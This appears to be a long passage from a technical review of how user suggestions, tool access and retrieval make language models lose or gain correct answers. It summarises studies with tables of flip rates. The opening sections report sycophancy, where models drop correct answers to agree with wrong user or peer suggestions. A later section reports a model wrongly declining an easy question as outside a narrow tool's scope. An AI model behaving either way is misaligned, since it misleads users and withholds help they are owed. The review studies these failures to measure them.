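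A fuller test would vary both whether the model was right and whether the user was right. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, did this with 14 open models and about 42,000 factual questions. They asked each question alone and again with a user's opinion, so they measured the effect of a suggestion made before the model answered. Their design gives four rates.

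| | User suggests the correct answer | User suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right when asked alone | Regression: it gives a wrong answer anyway | Sycophancy: it gives a wrong answer |
| Model is wrong when asked alone | Correction: it gives the correct answer | Self-correction: it finds the correct answer anyway |

Regression and self-correction are useful checks because agreement with the user can't explain them. A model that often abandons a correct answer right after the user suggests it is probably reacting to the extra text.

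Larger models were less likely to adopt a wrong suggestion. In most model families they were also more likely to adopt a correct one, but they were no better at finding the correct answer when both they and the user had been wrong. The phrase "We think the answer is..." had the strongest effect in both directions, producing the highest rate of correction when the suggestion was correct and lowering average accuracy from 57% to 28% when the suggestion was wrong. The phrase gave no information about the question, but it made the models more willing to agree with both correct and wrong suggestions.

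### When a correction is a bad sign

A model that gives way to every objection will fix many of its wrong answers if its users are usually right. Suppose it answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right. Its users know the subject well and object to 60% of the wrong answers but only 5% of the correct ones. The model gives way every time, so it fixes 120 answers and breaks 40, and its score rises by eight points. If less knowledgeable users object to 20% of its answers, right or wrong, the same behaviour fixes 40 and breaks 160, and the score falls by 12 points. The model did no checking in either case, so the eight-point gain came entirely from the users' knowledge.

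This also complicates the idea that a model should never change its answer without evidence, because an objection can itself be evidence. Three-quarters of the objections from the first group of users are justified. In most sycophancy tests, the user objects to every answer, so an objection gives no information about whether the answer is wrong. A model has no way of knowing which kind of user it is dealing with. Sonnet 4.6 avoided this problem on the arithmetic questions by recalculating after an objection and going with the result, so its corrections did not depend on the user being right.

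A helpful flip is therefore a bad sign when the same message, sent after a correct answer, would have changed that answer as easily. Qwen2.5-7B had a 98.2% recovery rate, but it also lost 95.5% of its correct answers when its peers were unanimously wrong. Another warning sign can appear in items that the model gets wrong both times. A model that checks suggestions should not replace its wrong answer with a different wrong answer from the user or peers. In the experiments by Qu and colleagues, 56.8% of initially wrong answers switched to the wrong answer that the peers had agreed on.

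## When does access to tools break answers the model had right?

Giving a model a calculator, a search engine or an image-cropping tool often raises its average score, but it can also make the model get questions wrong that it would have answered correctly alone. To count both effects, researchers run the same model on the same questions with and without tools. A harmful flip is a question that the model answers correctly without tools and wrongly with them.

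*ReVision* (2026) compared the answers of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, with and without search, web-page and Python tools on 11,572 questions about images. The tools raised accuracy on all six benchmarks, but some correct answers became wrong. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. In one, the model has learned the right identifier for something, but a web search returns a different one and the model calculates its answer from that. In the other, the search finds nothing and the model gives an empty answer, although it might have answered from memory.

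A model can also switch from a right answer to a wrong one when it never calls the tool, so it helps to separate the changes that follow a tool call from those that don't.

### Four ways a tool can change an answer

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this separation in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* with a framework called MED (Measure-Explain-Diagnose). A model learns what a tool does from the schema, a short description in its prompt. If an answer flips after the model calls the tool, the flip counts as call gain or call harm. If it flips when the model has seen the schema but made no call, it counts as schema gain or schema harm.

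Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right without tools, and the researchers then offer it one.

| Term | Pool of questions | How often the model calls, or doesn't | How often the answer flips | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call gain | 400 wrong alone | Calls on 50% | 30% | +60 |
| Schema gain | 400 wrong alone | No call on 50% | 5% | +10 |
| Call harm | 600 right alone | Calls on 25% | 20% | −30 |
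| Schema harm | 600 right alone | No call on 75% | 2% | −9 |

The tool adds a net 31 correct answers, or +3.1 points. Each term in the decomposition is the product of three factors, which Ma and colleagues call mass (the size of the pool), policy (how often the model calls the tool) and quality (how often the answer flips between right and wrong).

As a model improves, the tool has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to break. If this model got 800 questions right without the tool and every percentage in the table stayed the same, the tool would lower its score by 1.7 points.

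Calling tools too often can also lower accuracy. In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on its own successful examples of tool use. On school mathematics problems, its tool calls rose from 7 to 75 per 100 responses, and its accuracy fell from 64.2% to 48.6%. When they trained it on examples without tools instead, it made almost no calls and scored 64.6%.

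### What training with a tool improves

Ma and colleagues used MED to follow two vision models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, through reinforcement learning with a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image. Only Qwen3-VL-8B had earlier training with this tool. The reinforcement learning rewarded only correct final answers. The table shows averages over six benchmarks that test fine visual detail.

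| | Qwen2.5-VL before | Qwen2.5-VL after | Qwen3-VL before | Qwen3-VL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.4% | 63.4% | 53.0% | 69.3% |
| Accuracy with the tool | 41.9% | 65.4% | 61.2% | 74.2% |
| Correct answers lost after a call | 39.8% | 4.4% | 15.7% | 6.8% |
| Wrong answers fixed after a call | 9.7% | 13.2% | 41.1% | 36.6% |

Most of the improvement also appeared without the tool. Qwen2.5-VL gained about 23 points with the tool and 15 without it. Qwen3-VL improved more without the tool than with it, so the tool's net benefit shrank from about eight points to five. When Ma and colleagues repeated the training with no tool available, both models reached almost the same tool-free accuracy as before, so the tool-free gain did not come from practice with the tool.

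The models also changed far fewer correct answers to wrong ones after a tool call, and this drop was much larger than the margins of error. Changes in how often a call fixed a wrong answer were within those margins.

Ma and colleagues summarise the whole of training with a "tool contribution ratio", which is 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. They add how far tool-free accuracy moved during training to how far the gap between accuracy with and without tools moved, then divide the second amount by the total. The calculation ignores the direction of these movements. Qwen3-VL's gap moved against the tool, so its ratio doesn't mean that tool use supplied 22% of its improvement.

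The flat repair rate also needs careful interpretation because, as a model improves, the easier questions leave the pool of failures and the hard ones remain. Among questions the models got wrong before training, the share that a tool call fixed rose substantially, but it barely rose among those they still could not answer alone. The models learned to use the tool better, but mostly on questions they were also learning to answer without it.

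Ma and colleagues examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the tool, both before and after training, and still got wrong with it. The trained model did not call the tool on 271 of them. The researchers sampled 100 of those and judged that it should have called the tool on 82. On the other 99 questions, the model did call the tool, but it cropped the wrong area in 52 cases, and in another 37 it found the right area but gave the wrong answer.

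A small bonus for correct answers that used the tool did not solve this. It made Qwen2.5-VL call the tool more often both on questions it could already answer and on those it couldn't, which increased both call gain and call harm. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found that most tool calls by the image-reading agents it tested were on questions that a model without tools already got right, which left little room for those calls to help.

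The split between call harm and schema harm does not prove what caused each flip. A model may call tools more often on questions where its answer was already unstable. Ma and colleagues also did not run a baseline with repeated runs, so some flips in all four terms may be noise.

### Answers lost without a call

Before training, Qwen2.5-VL did worse with the tool than without it. When Ma and colleagues showed it the tool's schema but forbade it to use the tool, its accuracy fell from 48.4% to 42.6%, almost as low as when it could use the tool. This suggests that the extra text in the prompt caused much of the loss. Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell 13 points in the same test, but that model had learned to rely on the tool, so forbidding its use was an unusual handicap. In normal use, Qwen3-VL's schema gain and schema harm each accounted for only about 1% of questions.

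In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 easy questions in ten subjects and offered the model a tool from the same subject that could not help. For example, they asked for the indefinite integral of x² while offering a tool that evaluates only definite integrals. Across six models, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unnecessary tool offered | Trials with a tool call | Correct, tool offered with an added instruction |
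|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Flash-Lite lost 380 correct answers but called the tool only 39 times, so at least 341 of those losses came without a call. In one case, it correctly named the anemometer without a tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Flash-Lite would score very well on a test that checks only whether a model leaves an irrelevant tool alone. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, lost 289 correct answers and called the tool in 380 trials, so at least 169 of its losses came with a call.

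The added instruction told the models that tools are optional and do not limit which questions they may answer. Its success supports the explanation from Paturi and colleagues that some models treat a narrow tool as the limit of their job. With the instruction, GPT-OSS 20B called the tool less often on questions that needed it, and its accuracy on them fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. But Llama's accuracy on such questions rose from 35.0% to 87.2%, so restoring lost answers does not always mean giving up useful tool calls.

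The researchers also placed a successful tool call earlier in the conversation. This restored 410 of the 1,056 answers the models had lost when the tool appeared, but broke 232 others. Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered 64 answers and lost 81, so its score fell by only 3.4 points. Each model answered once per condition, so noise may explain some of these smaller changes, but it cannot explain Flash-Lite's 76-point drop.

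### The cost of the calling procedure

To use a tool, a model has to write its request in a fixed format, wait for the reply and continue from there. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured how much this procedure lowers performance. They call this loss the "tool-use tax".

The study compared four conditions. In the first, the model reasoned step by step without tools. In the second, it followed the format for tool calls, still without tools. In the third, it could make calls but received only a placeholder in reply. In the fourth, it received real results. The differences between neighbouring conditions measure how much the format lowers the score, how much the procedure of making calls lowers it, and how much real results raise it. These three differences add up to the net change.

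The model could use a calculator on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and search and comparison tools on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The first four columns of numbers are in percentage points. The flip counts are calculated from the accuracies and the share of the model's errors with tools that it also made without tools.

| Test and model | Format | Procedure | Real results | Net change | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
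|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −0.60 | −54.20 | +21.44 | −33.36 | 951 | 117 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | −12.84 | −27.64 | +24.84 | −15.64 | 460 | 69 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | −3.96 | −37.92 | +27.76 | −14.12 | 408 | 55 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | −3.87 | −14.23 | +15.63 | −2.47 | 112 | 68 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | −0.17 | −1.91 | +0.96 | −1.12 | 81 | 61 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | −1.40 | −0.78 | +1.57 | −0.62 | 90 | 79 |

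The evaluation used 2,500 mathematics items and 1,785 HotpotQA items, with each question appearing in five versions. With a calculator, Qwen3-4B got 45% of the mathematics items it had answered correctly without one wrong. On HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini's score hardly changed, but 169 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The placeholder makes the middle two columns less certain than their total. A model that asks a calculator for a calculation and gets a useless reply may do worse than one that only has to follow the procedure, which would exaggerate the loss from the procedure and the gain from real results by the same amount. These errors cancel in the total, which is −32.8 points for Qwen3-4B on mathematics. Much of the apparent gain from real results was recovery from damage caused by the experiment itself. Of the 673 mathematics items that Qwen3-4B solved with the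 real calculator but failed with the placeholder, it could solve 603 without tools.

Distracting text cannot be the main cause of the loss, although Zhang and colleagues present the loss as happening under distraction. Four of the five versions of each question contained added sentences that were related to the topic but irrelevant to the answer. On the original mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B scored 91.0% without tools and 51.2% with them, a larger gap than the average over all five versions. The other two models also had larger gaps on the original problems than on average.

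A more likely cause is that the models stopped too soon. In 58% of Qwen3-4B's failures with the calculator, it had made too few successful calls to complete the calculation. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect such cases and prompt the model to continue. On a held-out set of problems, this raised accuracy from 50.6% to 69.1%, and to 74.9% when the model also had to reflect after each calculation. The model scored 82.6% on the same problems without tools.

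### When a tool result replaces a right answer

In *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025, revised 2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-30B access to Python and a Wikipedia search on multiple-choice questions, and recorded the probability it assigned to each option before and after each call. On one question about the number of ways to choose 82 things from 85, the correct option combined two equivalent expressions for the answer, and the model assigned it a probability of 99%. Python then confirmed both expressions, but the model switched to an option with only the number, assigning that one 99% instead.

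Zhao and colleagues explain such cases with a formula for how a model combines its own view with the tool's. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability given to the correct answer:

log-odds after = (1 − w) × log-odds before + w × log-odds suggested by the tool

Here w is the weight the model gives to the tool. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 95%, the tool result suggests 70%, and w is one half, the model's final probability is 87%. The formula implies the best weight is zero whenever the model's own support for the correct answer is at least as strong as the tool's expected support.

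This conclusion depends on averaging the two views. If the tool's evidence were independent of the model's reasoning, a result that favoured the same answer by 70 to 30 should raise the model's confidence from 95% to about 98%. The formula therefore works better as a description of how a model can go wrong than as a general rule for using evidence.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the tool's expected support from the average probability of the correct answer after a call in similar cases. When the model's probability of the correct answer before the call was above this estimate, 15.2% of tool calls turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Otherwise, 0.5% did. Two other models showed the same pattern, with rates of 33.0% above the estimate and 0.9% otherwise for one, and 24.5% and 0.1% for the other.

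Part of this contrast comes from the denominator. A call can break an answer only if the model favoured the correct option beforehand. In about 67,000 of the 84,347 calls, the correct option started below 5%. These calls make up at least three-quarters of the second group, regardless of how they are split between the two groups. Leaving them out would raise the second group's harm rate from 0.5% to about 2% or more.

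The published figures also show that the model was less likely to lose answers it was more confident in. It lost about 28% of answers that started with a probability between 80% and 95%, but 14% of those that started at 95% or higher. Most harmful flips still came from the second group, because it contained most of the model's correct answers. A tool can add almost nothing to an answer that is already at 95%, so its average effect on these answers was negative even though the model lost a smaller share of them. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in net scores. Tools lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on three tests but raised it from 31.6% to 33.1% on questions about obscure subjects, where the model was weakest.

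### Is it regression to the mean?

Regression to the mean could account for some of the harm to confident answers. To allow for this, Zhao and colleagues kept each starting probability but randomly reassigned the observed changes in log-odds. They then counted how often the correct option's probability fell from above 50% to below it among calls where the model had started above the tool's expected support.

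| | Fell from above 50% to below |
|---|---|
| Real data | 15.3% |
| Changes shuffled among calls at the same stage on the same dataset | 6.1% |
| Changes shuffled among questions of similar difficulty | 10.2% |

Under the stricter shuffle, two-thirds of the drops would be expected by chance, which leaves about five percentage points attributable to the tool. Neither shuffle produced a drop rate as high as the observed one in 1,000 attempts.

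The shuffles may still understate the effect of chance. Regression to the mean makes high starting values fall more than low ones, and reassigning the changes at random removes this link between starting value and change. Shuffling within levels of difficulty restores part of the link, which may be why the expected rate rose. A more convincing test would let the model keep reasoning for a similar length without a tool result and count how many answers it lost.

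### The same false claim in different words

Zhao and colleagues' next experiment gives clearer evidence about cause. They took questions that the model had answered confidently and correctly until a tool call misled it, and people rewrote the misleading information as one short false claim. The researchers then gave the models each question again, with the claim in the prompt and no working tools, and varied only the words introducing the claim. The table shows how often the claim changed the answer.

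| How the prompt introduced the claim | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | Qwen3.5-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As something earlier reasoning may have overlooked | 78.6% | 44.1% | 85.0% | 69.2% |
| As a report from an external tool | 77.0% | 51.9% | 20.5% | 49.8% |
| As additional reference information | 63.7% | 26.8% | 41.9% | 44.1% |
| As a tool report, with a warning that tools can be wrong | 37.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 19.1% |

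When the prompt contained the introduction but no claim, Qwen3-Coder-30B changed only 2% to 10% of its answers, so the claim caused most of the flips. On average, a hint that the models had overlooked something was more damaging than a tool report, much as a user's objection can make a model abandon a correct answer.

These rates are higher than they would be for typical questions, because the researchers chose cases in which the same misinformation had already fooled Qwen3-Coder-30B. They also tested only false claims, so although the warning protected correct answers, it might have made the models ignore true results just as often. The instructions in the original runs were not to guess and to check facts and calculations with tools, which may have encouraged the model to trust the results too much.

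Some errors came from how the model used tool output, rather than from misleading output. Three experts reviewed 240 wrong answers that followed tool use. In 15% of them, the tool had returned a correct result that the model misapplied to the answer options. In another 25%, the model treated irrelevant results as support. The experts agreed only moderately on these labels, and some of the answers would have been wrong without tools as well.

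### Which cause applies?

These explanations are compatible, partly because the studies measure harm at different points. Zhao and colleagues start measuring after the model has seen the tools and begun its answer. If the offer of a tool has already stopped the model from answering, their before-and-after comparison misses that loss. Paturi and colleagues used tools that could not supply the answer, so trust in a tool's results explains little of Flash-Lite's loss. In the mathematics tests, the calculator's results were usually accurate, and the harm came from how the models used it.

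Telling a model that tools are optional addresses refusals to answer, while warning it that tool results can be wrong addresses misplaced trust in them. Neither would obviously help a model that stops a calculation halfway. Each team tested its remedy on the problem it had found, so there is no evidence yet that any remedy works on the other problems.

A developer can narrow down the cause by sorting the harmful flips by whether the model called a tool. Flips without a call suggest that the cause is the tool schema or how the model interprets its task. For flips after a call, a run with placeholder results can show whether the model fails even without seeing a real result, though the placeholder itself may cause harm. A second run without tools would show how many of the flips are noise.

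### Choosing between the two answers

Another option is to obtain one answer with tools and one without, then choose between them. Zhao and colleagues' rule for doing this, CASE, needs neither the correct answer nor any training, unlike the learned gates discussed later. It measures how concentrated the model's final probabilities are:

certainty = 1 − entropy ÷ log(number of options)

If the two answers differ, CASE chooses the more certain one. Certainty is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 if the probability is spread evenly across the options. With a larger budget, CASE can collect more answers, starting with the side that is losing.

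Qwen3-Coder-30B gave different answers with and without tools on 6,975 questions. The published rates imply that only the answer without tools was right on about 30% of these, only the answer with tools on about 27%, and neither on 44%. Always using tools would therefore have scored about the same as never using them, but each policy would have missed about 2,000 questions that the other got right. CASE chose the right answer on 37.7% of these questions, more than either fixed policy but well below the 56% that a perfect chooser would reach. Across the three models, it kept 60% to 81% of the answers that were right only without tools and 51% to 71% of those right only with them.

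Across all questions, CASE scored 3.8 points higher than an existing method that weights each answer by the model's own estimate of how likely that answer is to be correct. CASE showed no advantage on GPQA Diamond, a small set of difficult science questions, where the margin of error was more than two points either way.

CASE has to generate both answers, which in these experiments took about 55% more text than generating a tool-assisted answer alone. It also needs the model's probabilities for a fixed set of options, and the answer with the higher probability isn't always right. When the model gave a wrong answer after irrelevant or contradictory tool results, it assigned that answer a probability of at least 80% in 98% of cases.

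## Does adding or upgrading retrieval lose questions that worked before?

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system called a retriever finds documents related to a question, and software adds them to the model's prompt. The model can then answer using facts that it never learned or that have changed since its training.

In the largest item-by-item test, replacing an old document retriever lost few successful searches and gained many. Giving documents to a model that used to answer from memory has much more mixed results, because documents cannot improve an answer that the model already gets right.

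### Replacing a keyword search

Irankhah and Arif started from BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and replaced it with three neural retrievers. BGE and E5 convert questions and passages into lists of numbers and look for close matches, so they can find a relevant passage even when its wording differs from the question's. SPLADE still matches words but uses a neural network to weight each word. They tested the retrievers on 3,452 questions from Natural Questions and 7,405 from HotpotQA, both based on Wikipedia, and 648 financial questions from FiQA. They counted a search as successful if it found at least one relevant passage.

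With ten passages per question, BM25 succeeded on 1,600 questions from Natural Questions. E5 failed on 63 of these (a harm rate of 3.9%) but succeeded on 1,422 questions where BM25 had failed (a recovery rate of 76.8%). The success rate rose from 46.3% to 85.7%, with about 23 questions gained for every one lost. Churn was 43%, almost all of it from questions gained.

| Collection | New retriever | Harm rate, 1 passage | Harm rate, 10 passages | Harm rate, 50 passages | Helpful / harmful flips, 10 passages |
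|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | BGE | 37.5% | 6.1% | 2.3% | 1,274 / 97 |
| | E5 | 28.6% | 3.9% | 1.6% | 1,422 / 63 |
| | SPLADE | 32.5% | 5.6% | 1.6% | 1,137 / 89 |
| HotpotQA | BGE | 10.2% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 747 / 143 |
| | E5 | 10.1% | 2.4% | 0.9% | 745 / 156 |
| | SPLADE | 8.6% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 708 / 125 |
| FiQA | BGE | 19.4% | 9.2% | 2.4% | 184 / 28 |
| | E5 | 23.0% | 12.4% | 5.8% | 165 / 38 |
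| | SPLADE | 18.0% | 9.2% | 4.6% | 117 / 28 |

Irankhah and Arif tested five search depths. Helpful flips outnumbered harmful ones by more than three to one in all 45 combinations of collection, retriever and depth. Replacing BM25 therefore produces large net gains and usually few harmful flips.

Chance doesn't explain the flips. When Irankhah and Arif reran BM25, it returned the same 50 passages for each question as before, so repeat runs produced no flips. Small changes to BM25's settings lost 20 or 23 of the 1,600 successes on Natural Questions, compared with 63 to 97 for the new retrievers.

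The gains depend on how much room BM25 left for improvement. E5's training data also included Natural Questions, which probably helped it there. Replacing one modern retriever, BGE, with another, E5, would gain 64 and lose 77 of the 6,484 HotpotQA questions on which BM25 succeeded. Of the 306 such questions in FiQA, it would gain 10 and lose 20. These counts leave out the questions that BM25 failed, but they suggest that a developer who already has a good retriever should expect a much less favourable ratio of gains to losses than one replacing BM25.

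### How depth and the definition of success change the harm rate

The harm rate was between 8.6% and 37.5% with one passage per question, but between 0.7% and 5.8% with fifty. A new retriever that ranks the relevant passage second fails the one-passage test but passes all the others. The denominator also grows, since BM25 succeeded on only 517 Natural Questions searches with one passage and on 2,347 with fifty. But the number of losses fell too, from 194 to 55 for BGE. Even with one passage, where BGE lost more than a third of BM25's successes, it succeeded on 902 searches where BM25 had failed.

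On HotpotQA and FiQA, a success was more likely to be lost if BM25 had ranked the relevant passage low. BGE and E5 dropped a relevant HotpotQA passage from their top ten about 1.5% of the time when BM25 had ranked it first, and 7.6% of the time when BM25 had ranked it between sixth and tenth. About half of the HotpotQA losses still came from searches where BM25 had ranked a relevant passage first, because those searches were so common.

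A stricter definition of success raises the harm rate. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one passage, so finding one relevant passage may not be enough to answer. When Irankhah and Arif required all the relevant passages to appear in the top ten, the harm rates rose from about 2% to 13.7% for BGE, 12.3% for E5 and 17.3% for SPLADE, which had previously had the lowest rate of the three. BGE's rate rose both because its losses increased from 143 to 334 and because BM25's successes fell from 6,484 to 2,432. The net gains were still large. BGE, for example, fixed 2,180 searches under the stricter rule.

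Some of the recorded losses may not be real. The answer key may not list every relevant passage, so a new retriever can find an unlisted one and get no credit for it.

### Why most lost searches did not become lost answers

Irankhah and Arif gave the ten HotpotQA passages from each retriever to Qwen2.5-7B and compared its answers. The three new retrievers had 424 lost searches between them, but only 76 of these (18%) turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In 345 cases, the model had already answered wrongly from BM25's passages. In the other 79, it had answered correctly, and all but three of those answers became wrong.

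When the model had been answering correctly, losing the passage therefore nearly always led to a wrong answer, but this model seldom answered correctly. Even in a comparison sample of 424 cases where both searches had succeeded, it answered only 105 correctly from BM25's passages. A stronger model might have more correct answers to lose, but it might also produce more of them without the passage.

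An upgrade can break answers even when no search is lost. In the comparison sample, BGE's passages turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 9 of 143 such cases (6.3%). If that rate held for all 6,341 questions on which both BM25 and BGE succeeded, about 400 correct answers would be lost, compared with 24 from lost searches. The sample is small, and the rate for E5 was only 1.3%, but even that would mean about 80 lost answers, compared with 33 from E5's lost searches. Developers therefore have to compare the answers themselves to know how many an upgrade breaks. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also found that better retrieval did not consistently improve answers, possibly because extra passages make the right evidence harder to pick out.

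### Mixing the old and new rankings

A developer can also keep BM25 and combine its results with the new retriever's. The simplest method takes passages alternately from the two lists, skipping duplicates. Reciprocal rank fusion instead gives each passage a score and keeps the highest:

score = 1 ÷ (60 + rank in the old list) + 1 ÷ (60 + rank in the new list)

A passage that appears in only one list gets only one of the two terms. The table shows the results for E5 with BM25. Every method returns ten passages except the last, which keeps the full top ten from both lists.

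| Method | Natural Questions, helpful / harmful | HotpotQA, helpful / harmful | FiQA, helpful / harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 alone | 1,422 / 63 | 745 / 156 | 165 / 38 |
| Alternating | 1,237 / 32 | 708 / 37 | 135 / 20 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 1,009 / 12 | 676 / 31 | 135 / 15 |
| Both lists (up to 20 passages) | 1,422 / 0 | 745 / 0 | 165 / 0 |

On HotpotQA, alternating prevented 119 harmful flips and gave up 37 helpful ones, so it also improved the net result. On Natural Questions, fusion prevented 51 harmful flips but gave up 413 helpful ones. That trade makes sense only if losing one successful search matters more than gaining eight new ones.

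Fusion gives up so many because of how the formula scores passages. If each list contains 50 passages, a passage ranked last in both lists scores 2 ÷ 110, or 0.018, while a passage ranked first in one list and missing from the other scores 1 ÷ 61, or 0.016. Any passage that both retrievers found therefore ranks above any passage that only one found, and the new retriever's best passages are often ones that BM25 missed.

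If both lists are kept, every search that succeeded with BM25 still succeeds, because all of BM25's passages are still there. But the model may have to read twice as much text, and the additional passages can still change its answer.

### Answering with and without documents

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) describes earlier research on when documents help a model that could answer from memory. Longpre and colleagues (2021) examined conflicts between memory and documents, and Mallen and colleagues (2023) examined how the benefit of retrieval depends on how well known a question's subject is. A model's training data usually contains far more about famous people and places than about obscure ones, so documents about the famous ones add less.

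Adding retrieval lost some questions that a model had answered correctly without it in a small test from September 2026. For *In RAG We Trust?*, Fasolino (2026) asked a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B questions about well-known subjects. It answered 83.7% correctly from memory but only 77.6% with retrieved documents. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without documents and replied "Not enough information" with them. Fasolino counted eight questions lost this way, where the search had missed the relevant facts.

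The test had only 37 distinct questions, which Fasolino repeated to get 147 answers in each condition, so the six-point gap is nine answers. The instructions also differed. With documents, the model had to answer only from them or say they were insufficient, while without documents it could use its own knowledge. It declined to answer in 12.2% of the runs with documents, which is twice the gap, and in all 147 runs with irrelevant documents. This instruction may therefore account for the whole gap.

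*LUCID* (2026) measured the effect of a mismatch like this. GPT-5-mini was 76.6% accurate at grading steps in a chain of reasoning, but only 55.0% accurate when its prompt included retrieved examples. That prompt also left out the earlier steps of the reasoning. Restoring them recovered 14.9 of the 21.6 points lost, so about two-thirds of the apparent harm from retrieval came from the missing steps.

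### Larger tests

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (Gupta, Surolia and colleagues, 2026) reports full flip matrices for six models. The models sorted 1,680 chatbot conversations into seven categories, such as panic attack, trauma or no risk, with and without similar examples labelled by clinicians. The rates in the table come from the counts in those matrices.

| Model | Correct without examples | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Net change |
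|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 811 | 124 | 535 | 15.3% | 61.6% | +24.5 |
| o4-mini | 1,199 | 81 | 212 | 6.8% | 44.1% | +7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,279 | 76 | 184 | 5.9% | 45.9% | +6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,312 | 88 | 154 | 6.7% | 41.8% | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1,318 | 87 | 114 | 6.6% | 31.5% | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,310 | 189 | 172 | 14.4% | 46.5% | −1.0 |

GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar harm rates, but GPT-4.1 nano gained 24.5 points while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost one point. Most of the difference comes from their starting accuracy. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had started at GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy and kept its own harm and recovery rates, it would have gained about 17 points.

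Gemini 2.5 Flash began at almost the same accuracy as Pro but lost fewer than half as many correct answers, so starting accuracy doesn't fully explain the losses. The examples made Pro much more likely to flag risk. It recognised 86.1% of panic attacks, up from 56.3%, but correctly cleared only 75.2% of harmless conversations, down from 90.1%. Gupta and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the chatbot, argue that a missed crisis is worse than a false alarm. They ran each condition only once, so some of the flips may be noise. Sorting conversations with labelled examples is also a different task from answering questions with documents.

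Web search produced a more favourable result on factual questions. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, asked models 783 questions about events from before their training ended and let them decide whether to search. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 of them. Among those, it lost 33 of the 243 answers it had right without searching (13.6%) and fixed 295 of the 438 it had wrong (67.4%). The counts of lost and fixed answers for the other three models are less reliable because they are inconsistent with the overall accuracies in the paper.

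The gains can be larger when the model knows little about the subject. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), retrieval cut the share of wrong answers from about 56% to between 2% and 3% on 1,000 questions, each asked three times. So at most 3% of the answers can have gone from correct to wrong, although others may have gone from correct to a refusal. Sometimes a refusal is the right response. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improved accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% but made models 12.8% worse at declining questions that have no answer.

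Medical exams show the opposite pattern, probably because models already know much of the material. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on ten biomedical datasets. On multiple-choice questions, retrieval lowered Mistral-7B's average accuracy from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%, depending on the document collection. The paper reports only averages, but these are enough to calculate a minimum number of harmed answers. On one exam, retrieving research abstracts lowered Mistral's accuracy from 72.6% to 61.3%, so at least 11.3% of the answers must have gone from correct to wrong.

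Better documents did not always help. Nourbakhsh and colleagues picked 100 questions for which every retriever had found enough information to answer. Llama-3.1-70B scored 41% without documents and up to 66% with them, but Qwen2.5-72B scored 38% without documents and no higher with them. Adding 20 unrelated documents lowered Llama's score with BM25 from 66% to 26%, below the 41% it scored without documents.

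In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), conventional retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.0 points on a set of difficult clinical cases. According to the study, retrieval should be most useful for new guidelines, a hospital's own protocols and a patient's records, which a model cannot have learned in training and benchmarks rarely include. Exam results may therefore understate retrieval's value in a hospital.

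Adding retrieval can make very small models miss many questions they answered correctly before. Pandey found that a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B answered only 18.5% of questions correctly without retrieval. With retrieved passages, it missed 51.2% of the questions it had answered correctly and corrected 8.0% of those it had missed, for a net loss of about three points. When the passages were certain to contain the answer, it still lost 41.6% of its correct answers but gained 4.2 points overall.

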